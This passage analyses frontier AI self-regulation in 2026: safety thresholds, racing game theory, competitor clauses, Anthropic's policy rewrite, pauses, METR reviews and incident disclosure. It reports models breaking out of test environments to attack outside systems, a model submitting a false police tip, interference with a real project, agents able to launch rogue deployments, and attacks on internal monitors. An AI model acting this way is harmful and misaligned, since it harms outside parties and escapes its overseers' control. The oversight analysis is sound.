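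Revisions can also make a framework stricter. Version 3.1 recommends better security for models that cross the cyberattack threshold. It also adds lower "Tracked Capability Levels", which mark the point at which a model could cause significant but not severe harm. These levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and misalignment, but not cyberattacks.

A threshold may also influence a company before any model crosses it. OpenAI says that in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it set out steps to strengthen safeguards, expand testing, work with outside experts and add security controls. Karnofsky hoped for this effect when he described scaling policies as a forcing function. This is OpenAI's own account, and the company might have taken some of these steps anyway, but it is reasonable evidence that a company-set threshold can get staff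 working on a problem in advance.

#### The search for common thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, is trying to bring its members' methods closer together. Its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes emerging practice across the industry in testing for dangerous abilities, and the Forum presents it as a snapshot of a fast-moving science. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) was the first report in the Forum's series on frameworks that dealt with one specific danger.

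In its guidance on cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum asks companies to write detailed threat scenarios that name the attacker, the weaknesses exploited, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. Companies should then identify the stages that hold attackers back and assess whether a model could help attackers get through them. Google already does something similar. It studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and asked experts to estimate what each stage had cost.

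If every company described its scenarios like this, outsiders could compare the companies' reasoning much more easily. They could see, for example, that one company had considered ransomware gangs while another had considered only foreign intelligence services. But two companies could use the same scenario and still act at different points, one when a model halves the cost of the attack and the other when it cuts the cost tenfold. To choose between those points, they would have to agree on how much risk is acceptable, and METR (2025) found no consensus on that.

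#### Anthropic's declaration of November 2026

Supporters can also point to Anthropic, which declared a threshold met when it might have waited. Its policy contains a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, and the threshold applies whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it. In November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing to sell shares to the public that it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

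This counts against the strongest version of the critics' argument, that a company under pressure not to declare a threshold crossed will always find a reason to wait. Anthropic had an obvious reason to wait, since its current models had not yet produced the acceleration, but it did not. The episode is weaker evidence about thresholds that would stop a product from going on sale. Prospective investors may well be pleased to hear that a company's models will soon speed up its research, but would probably be less pleased to hear that its next model could help build a biological weapon. A company also has legal reasons to be frank about risks in such a document.

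In February 2025, Google's threshold for the same danger covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. In September, Google removed the word "can" and the example of a doubling. The threshold now applies only once the acceleration has happened, although the company's alert thresholds are supposed to give warning before then. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, though AI was automating some parts of the work.

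The two companies may be progressing at different speeds. But a company with Google's rule and Anthropic's expectations could truthfully report that it had not crossed its threshold for accelerated research, because the acceleration it expected had not yet happened.

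## Incentives: whether safety commitments hold under competition

How willing a company is to keep an expensive safety commitment depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. A simple game-theory model shows why a company might break a commitment its managers would like to keep, and what could lead them to keep it.

### A game between two companies

Two companies, A and B, have each built a model whose safeguards are not ready. Each can hold its model back or release it now. The table shows their payoffs in arbitrary units, with A's first.

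| | B holds back | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A ships** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by also holding back and 4 by shipping. If B ships, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by shipping. A therefore does better by shipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both ship and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example of a collective action problem. Trust does not solve it, because A gains by shipping even if it is certain that B will keep its word.

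In this game, shipping is always worth 1 more than holding back, so an expected penalty above 1 reverses the choice. With a 25% chance of detection and a fine of 5, the expected penalty is 1.25. A company that ships alone then gets 2.75 on average, less than the 3 it would get if both held back. If both ship, each gets −0.25 on average, less than the 0 it would get by holding back while the other shipped. If one unit is worth $100 million, the fine has to exceed $400 million with the same chance of detection, far more than the $1 million per violation that California's SB 53 allows. Lost customers or a lawsuit could also deter a company from shipping if the loss were large and likely enough.

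The game changes if mutual restraint is worth 4 to each company and shipping alone is worth only 3, perhaps because an accident would badly hurt the company that shipped. The other payoffs stay the same. A company now does best by holding back if it expects its rival to hold back, and by shipping if it expects its rival to ship. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and in it trust is enough to make restraint the better choice. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* to A and shipping is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half.

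Companies find it harder to trust each other as their number grows. If a company thinks each of five rivals is 80% likely to hold back, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all five hold back is about 33%.

Which game the companies are playing depends on the market and the technology. The most important factor is how much a company gains by releasing a model while its competitors hold back. It gains a lot if customers who switch to it tend to stay, or if a better model helps it build the next one sooner. It gains less if it would bear much of the harm from an accident. It also matters whether every serious competitor prefers mutual restraint to a race, since one that prefers to race can lead the others to abandon restraint.

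Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic doubts that the prisoner's dilemma describes the industry well. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If those companies do not want mutual restraint, they would gain little from a voluntary agreement.

Other evidence fits an assurance game better. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities and warned that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026), although Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. But public agreement is weak evidence about which game the companies are playing. In both games a company gains when its rival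 holds back, so it has a reason to endorse restraint whatever it intends to do itself.

A shared, measurable limit would provide better evidence of whether safety commitments hold under competition. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, which falls as models improve. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would help but warn that developers could game the measure.

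### A race with one winner

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a more extreme contest, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

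A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The term *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows any team's ability, including their own, each of the *n* teams settles on the safety level

*s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*),

or on complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and full enmity, *s* is one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%. If the two teams have an enmity of only one half, they choose complete safety. A higher *μ* also reduces the risk, because ability then counts for more than cutting corners.

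The race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's ability. In the 50% example, this knowledge raises the average chance of disaster to about 67%. A team that knows it is far ahead can be careful, but one that knows its rival is close behind cuts its precautions. This result concerns knowledge of the teams' abilities, so it is not an argument against openness about safeguards.

The model assumes that one team wins everything, that each team chooses its safety level once, and that precautions always slow a team down. It leaves out agreements, penalties and governments. Real AI companies release new models every few months, and several can make money at the same time, so falling behind hurts a company but is rarely final. The pressure on them is probably weaker than in the model. On the other hand, a disaster in this model hurts every team, unlike in the model by Han and colleagues,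 yet the teams still accept large risks.

### Competitor clauses

Some companies' safety frameworks include a competitor clause, which lets the company relax its safeguards in response to what rivals do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined the thirteen organisations that had published frameworks by October 2025. At least six of them explicitly or implicitly measured the risk of their models against competitors' models.

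| Company | Provision as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | May lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones. It must then acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to act. |
| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must announce the change, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk and stay more protective than the rival. |
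| Google DeepMind | May adjust its security if a model is not meaningfully different in capability from public models with weaker security. |
| Meta | Treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe scenario would not occur without that particular model. |
| Microsoft | Considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download. |
| Amazon | Considers whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools. |

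Anthropic and OpenAI had the most explicit clauses. Microsoft's and Amazon's provisions could have a similar effect, but are included only for comparison. Meta and Anthropic have since rewritten theirs.

One argument for such a clause is that a company may prevent little harm by refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent if anyone can already download a model that will. Its filters also annoy chemists who ask harmless questions. Another argument is that the clause protects a careful company from being the only one that holds back, which may make it more willing to adopt a demanding framework.

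To use the clause safely, the company must correctly judge that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would add little to the total risk. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it was unsure whether its own model had crossed a threshold. Judging a rival's model is even harder, since the rival may keep some safeguards secret. Competitive pressure may also encourage a company to overrate a rival's model or underrate the rival's safeguards.

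Even with accurate information, the total risk may rise. A would-be attacker may not know about the less protected model, or may find it harder to use. Two models with different strengths can also be more useful to an attacker than either one alone. Accidents are likely to increase with the number of people using poorly protected models. And if each such model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one of two escapes is nearly 2%.

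Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which these clauses could lower standards across the industry. One is a race to the bottom, in which one careless company relaxes its safeguards and the others quickly follow. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would help, but the company could keep that promise with safeguards only slightly better than a rival's very weak ones.

Risk can also rise gradually, as in the risk creep that the Frontier Model Forum warns of, but across several companies. If five companies each make a change that raises total risk by 5%, the total rises by about 28%, and after three rounds of such changes it has doubled. Williams and colleagues point out that a competitor clause would seem odd in aviation, where an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

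Legal risk might make a company hesitate to use its clause. If it weakens a safeguard it once considered necessary, it may struggle to argue in court that any resulting harm was unforeseeable.

### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the best-known promise to stop if safeguards were not ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless measures were in place to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

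#### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic's main reason was the collective action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which retains the argument, warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

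Anthropic also said its thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Evidence this ambiguous was a weak basis for asking governments or rivals to act.

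Finally, Anthropic thought it might be impossible to meet the policy's higher safety levels alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that nobody could yet achieve the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

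Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained his reasoning in *responsible scaling policy v3*, and part of his account supports the critics of self-regulation. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build the expected defences against state-backed attackers by then, except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. Finding that a model had crossed one of those thresholds would therefore have set the company back severely, which created the pressure he described to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities.

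A decision made two weeks before the rewrite shows how such pressure could matter. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Version 3.0 then removed that threshold and kept only a higher one for AI research.

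This does not prove that the February decision was wrong. Anthropic disclosed its doubts, and on the same day it published a report on the risk of Opus 4.6 sabotaging its work.

#### What replaced the pause commitment

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its own commitment to its existing safeguards against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons, but turned stronger security against theft by state-backed hackers into a recommendation for the industry. It also introduced risk reports and a roadmap of non-binding goals. If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model partly because rivals' models are risky too, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

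Anthropic also replaced its old competitor clause with promises that depend on rivals in a different way:

- If it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
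- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The old clause set strict safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if others were lax. The new promises set a more modest baseline and require Anthropic to do more if others do, or if it has a clear lead. They suit an assurance game, in which a company wants to hold back as long as its rivals do. The promise about a clear lead also fits *Racing to the Precipice*, which finds that a leader can take more care when its rivals are far behind.

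The conditions for a delay will be hard to meet. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not know enough about its rivals to tell whether the conditions are met. Dario Amodei has written that leading American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*), so Anthropic will seldom have a clear lead. Karnofsky regards these promises more as a signal of Anthropic's intentions than as a solution to the coordination problem.

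They may still become relevant soon. A model counts as "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. In November 2026, Anthropic declared that threshold met based on the models it expects to build. But Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed it.

#### GovAI's assessment and the charge of a broken promise

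Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for GovAI, that they at first had a rather negative view of the rewritten policy. They thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been an alarming public signal, whereas a report that admits a high risk and then justifies a release would attract much less attention. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitment without copying the new reports.

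Williams and Freund came to view the policy more favorably as they studied it. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. If the company had retained its promise to pause and then used its old competitor clause, it would have had a reason to understate how much risk its own models added. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do, and they valued the new reports for covering some internal models and explaining decisions to proceed. But they argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation that would solve it.

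Other critics call the rewrite a broken promise, and some say that people made career decisions partly because of the old policy. They argue that a company has not made a commitment if it can change the rule whenever it becomes inconvenient. Karnofsky replies that he always expected the policy to change a great deal and had already written about escape clauses. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

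The history of the old competitor clause partly supports both sides. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Ordinary commercial competition would not have qualified. In October 2024, it widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The promise was conditional from then on, but the condition was in a footnote, and the policy still opened with the commitment not to train or deploy unsafe models. Critics are right that Anthropic withdrew a promise it had let people rely on, but it had already given up much of that promise sixteen months before the rewrite.

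#### Later versions

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 but did not restore the pause commitment. Version 3.1, in April, made it clearer that the company was free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2, later that month, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

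Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. It requires Anthropic to disclose when it has removed material from a public risk report, but it lets the company share the complete version with as few as 200 employees, instead of with all staff who have regular clearance. It also changed the threshold for automated AI research. A model no longer crosses the threshold just because AI tools make research much faster, if overall progress stays constant or slows. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the latest on 2 December 2026.

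There is some evidence that the non-binding goals motivate staff. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards on 6 October, almost three months before its target date. The company judged the system against the results of its bug bounties for biological weapons filters. The work was useful, but finishing it early did not require Anthropic to delay a product, so it does not test whether a non-binding goal can do what the pause commitment was meant to do.

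### Warnings and pauses in 2026

Companies' conduct is better evidence than the wording of their policies, and some of the clearest evidence that competition weakens caution comes from OpenAI. The New York Times reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (September 2026) that two employees had raised concerns with top executives months before the company's models escaped their tests and attacked other organisations. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time.

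The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, either to judge how advanced they were or to keep them secure, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the same article. They said the company took no extra precautions in response. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

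If the report is accurate, it describes almost exactly what the structural critics predict, because executives cited a release date as their reason for not slowing the tests. It does not establish that closer monitoring would have prevented the attacks. It also does not show how often OpenAI rejects such warnings, because reporters are more likely to hear about warnings that preceded a disaster.

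David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's framework for preparing for risks and oversaw the safety reports for twelve frontier model releases. After resigning, he wrote that the company hurried from one launch to the next without taking the care he thought necessary, according to 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026). An Anthropic researcher who resigned at about the same time said that competition was overriding safety at Anthropic and its rivals. People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff, but Robinson had unusually direct knowledge of the release process.

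Employees can restrain a company only if it is reasonably safe for them to object. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three former employees said OpenAI had fired them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. They also feared it would retreat from a recent safety commitment. OpenAI denied both charges and said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information.

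OpenAI has also paused work voluntarily, which the most pessimistic version of the critics' argument does not predict. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026) reports that on 18 August 2026 the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI also announced it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

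These pauses followed a summer of embarrassing incidents. They are evidence that a visible failure can make holding back more attractive, because continuing then brings a greater risk of lawsuits, regulation and further damage to the company's reputation. They are weaker evidence that a company will stop before anything has gone wrong.

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November is more relevant to that question. Amodei said the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, so that it could first improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. He said no actual or suspected incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced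 AI models to improve safety*).

This resembles what the old pause commitment would have required, though Anthropic had dropped that commitment nine months earlier. Karnofsky's supporters can say that a company can act responsibly without a rigid promise. Critics can reply that the decision was entirely at Anthropic's discretion. Outsiders also cannot easily tell a deliberate pause from an ordinary gap between training runs. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and was moving on to the next stage.

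Anthropic's six-week delay may do little to slow AI development. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, although the forecasting group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks, so the company can probably make up most of the lost time. The estimate covers only the pace of AI, and the delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to make the model much harder to steal.

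The delay may not have hurt Anthropic much either. Parekh relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of Amodei's plans. This counts against the claim that investors will always punish a company for restraint, but the rise would also make sense if investors thought the delay was too short to hurt the business.

Amodei believes that careful conduct can bring a commercial advantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says many recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. In the two-company game, this would raise the payoff for holding back. The mechanism is plausible for skilled researchers, because every leading company wants to hire them. However, Amodei's evidence is his own experience,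 and he agrees that a commercial race to the bottom is also "very real".

Dario Amodei's proposals give a rough idea of how much further Anthropic would go if its rivals had to do the same. He wants a legal speed limit that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. The wait in Anthropic's own experiment is 14 days, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers hopelessly inadequate.

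Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days and a 60-day wait by about 126. The delays are not longer because researchers would keep working with the previous model during the wait. Amodei may have chosen the shorter period partly because it is a trial. But if competition explains most of the difference between the two periods, Anthropic is willing to wait at least four times as long when a law binds its rivals as when it acts alone.

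## Visibility: what regulators and outsiders can see and check

Many disputes about self-regulation, such as whether Anthropic's six-week delay was a real sacrifice, are hard to settle because the company involved holds most of the evidence. An overseer would need at least five kinds of information to settle them. The table shows roughly how available each was in late 2026, with California's SB 53 as the example of a legal duty.

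| What an overseer needs | Published by choice | Disclosed under SB 53 | Usually private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Scores and summaries in safety reports | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments when a model is released | Full test records, and results under rules the company has dropped |
| Internal deployment | Parts of Anthropic's risk reports; one METR pilot study | Regular risk summaries, sent to a state office | Which unreleased models staff use, since when and for what |
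| Incidents | Company accounts, when the company chooses | Critical incidents, reported to the state office | Near misses, and when the company first noticed a problem |
| Reasons for rule changes | Change logs and blog posts | A justification for each material change | Drafts, and the test results their authors had seen |
| A record over time | Old versions of frameworks; scores of released models | No duty to keep results comparable | Scores of unreleased models on the same tests |

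A record over time is especially hard to reconstruct later. Watchorn and Frederiksen count the lack of regular reports on how much models could help a cyberattacker, for example, as part of the regulatory blind spot they criticize. Experts disagree about what meaningful transparency requires, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, but one common demand is for enough benchmark results, survey data, forecasts and attack tests to let outsiders judge a company's safety claims.

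### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most informative test of outside access so far is METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of AI models for the work.

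METR saw training metrics, figures on computing power and staffing, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems. The company could refuse individual requests. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

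Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. Progress on this score since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

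Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on them. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing the confidential information. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

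#### What METR found in the August risk report

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

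The difference is small, but it matters because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a danger threshold at a doubling of the rate of AI progress. The policy treats such a doubling as "dramatic acceleration" if automated research plausibly explains a substantial part of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but adds that those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already.

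Outside review therefore found an important omission. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, since the company's best estimate was below two, but it left out how close the company thought it might be to the threshold. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic declared the acceleration threshold met. It cited its own expectations, so the timing does not prove that METR changed the company's mind.

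Anthropic deserves some credit for leaving in METR's comparison of the two versions, which it apparently could have redacted. But the arrangement is still weak, because a less candid company could have given METR the same access and then removed the comparison. Readers would have learned that something important was missing, but not that the company had been less certain in private.

METR's earlier reviews give some reason to trust its independence. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging Anthropic's work and found the evidence generally clearly presented. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a staff survey whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. The report also relied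 substantially on non-public tests and monitoring, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave them out. Such a critical review can embarrass a company, but the company still decides how to respond.

### Models at work before release

Many safety checks take place just before a company releases a model. The voluntary federal review created in June 2026, for example, applies to certain models before release, so a model that a company keeps for its own staff may never be reviewed. Internal deployment, a company's use of a model in its own operations, also carries risks. A model with access to the company's code might interfere with the training of its successor, and thieves could steal an unreleased model.

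Unreleased models also make it harder for outsiders to judge the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise steady pace. The scores of internal models make this reading much harder to defend. METR could date those models because it knew when most of Anthropic's employees had gained access to each one. Outsiders also fall further behind as progress speeds up. If progress becomes twice as fast, a three-month delay between internal use and release hides as much progress as a six-month delay did before.

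METR's wider pilot study covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and told it how staff used and monitored AI. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust against attempts to stop it. METR expected this robustness to increase substantially within months.

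METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

The participating companies could not veto the pilot's public report, which METR considered an improvement on some earlier agreements. But METR let any company withdraw without public mention before approving the use of its private information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected the study's design and some of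 METR's judgements.

### Incidents outside the test

In 2026, models being tested at several companies reached real outside systems, and the public learned about most of these incidents from the developers. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta confirmed a case of its own in August, and Google confirmed one in September. OpenAI reported that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

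The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing organisation, reported one further case. During a test the institute ran in July, Claude Mythos 5 interfered with a real software project. The institute published its detailed analysis in October and said no harm had resulted.

The sharpest complaint about delay came from the Philadelphia police. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to their website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed the tip publicly on 9 October, along with other unintended actions its models had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. The tip had been marked as spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact of these actions as minimal.

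The police complaint covers two problems that need different remedies. A company must first notice what its model has done, which takes good monitoring. It must then tell the people affected, and a deadline may be enough to ensure that. A deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident does not help it discover the incident sooner, and may give it a reason not to look hard.

People also disagree about which incidents companies should have to report. In a brief on incident reporting, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues for a clear definition based on evidence of harm, with near misses and less severe incidents generally shared through voluntary channels. This would keep a regulator from receiving thousands of trivial reports. But an incident can be important even if it causes little harm. After the false tip and the other website incidents, Anthropic suspended live internet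 access for all its internal evaluations, which suggests it learned something important from events with little direct impact.

Outside investigation can make a company's account of an incident easier to check. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods in an appendix but omitted its prompts and code. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, believes a careful reader of that report can interpret the evidence about as well as she can. Readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic could not, because so much of the evidence was missing. The same evaluator's work can be much easier or harder to check, depending on what the company lets it publish.

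### The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals

Outside reviewers depend on employees to tell them which documents to ask for and what the numbers mean. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" over sensitive information and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

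The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a joint letter, the researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company may have good reason to limit what its staff send to an outside evaluator, even one it has agreed to work with. If the researchers ignored a clear limit, OpenAI could reasonably object. But dismissing safety researchers over contact with an evaluator may make their colleagues more cautious, whatever the company intended. To judge the dispute, an outsider would need to see the rule, the messages and any earlier instructions to the three researchers, but the public has only the two sides'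 descriptions of them.

A written agreement between the company and the evaluator could reduce such disputes by listing what employees may share and with whom. It would work better if employees could also contact the evaluator without their managers' knowledge, because those with the most worrying information may otherwise be the most afraid to pass it on.

### A federal review with unpublished rules

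Governments can also be opaque. The August 2026 voluntary framework for federal reviews of frontier models remained unpublished, so the smaller companies that complained about its secrecy may eventually face expectations they had no chance to comment on.

There may be good reasons to keep parts of the official review process secret. Publishing the exact cyberattack or biological weapons tests could help developers tune their models to pass, or show attackers which abilities worry officials most. But those reasons do not apply to basic rules about which models qualify, how long a review lasts, who sees the results and what happens if officials find a serious danger.

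Without those rules, outsiders can't tell what a completed federal review means. It might mean that officials tested the model for weeks and the company fixed every serious problem, or that they looked at it for a day and the company ignored their advice. A confidential review can still make a model safer, but it gives the public little reason for confidence if nobody can see the standard.

### Evaluations that the company arranges

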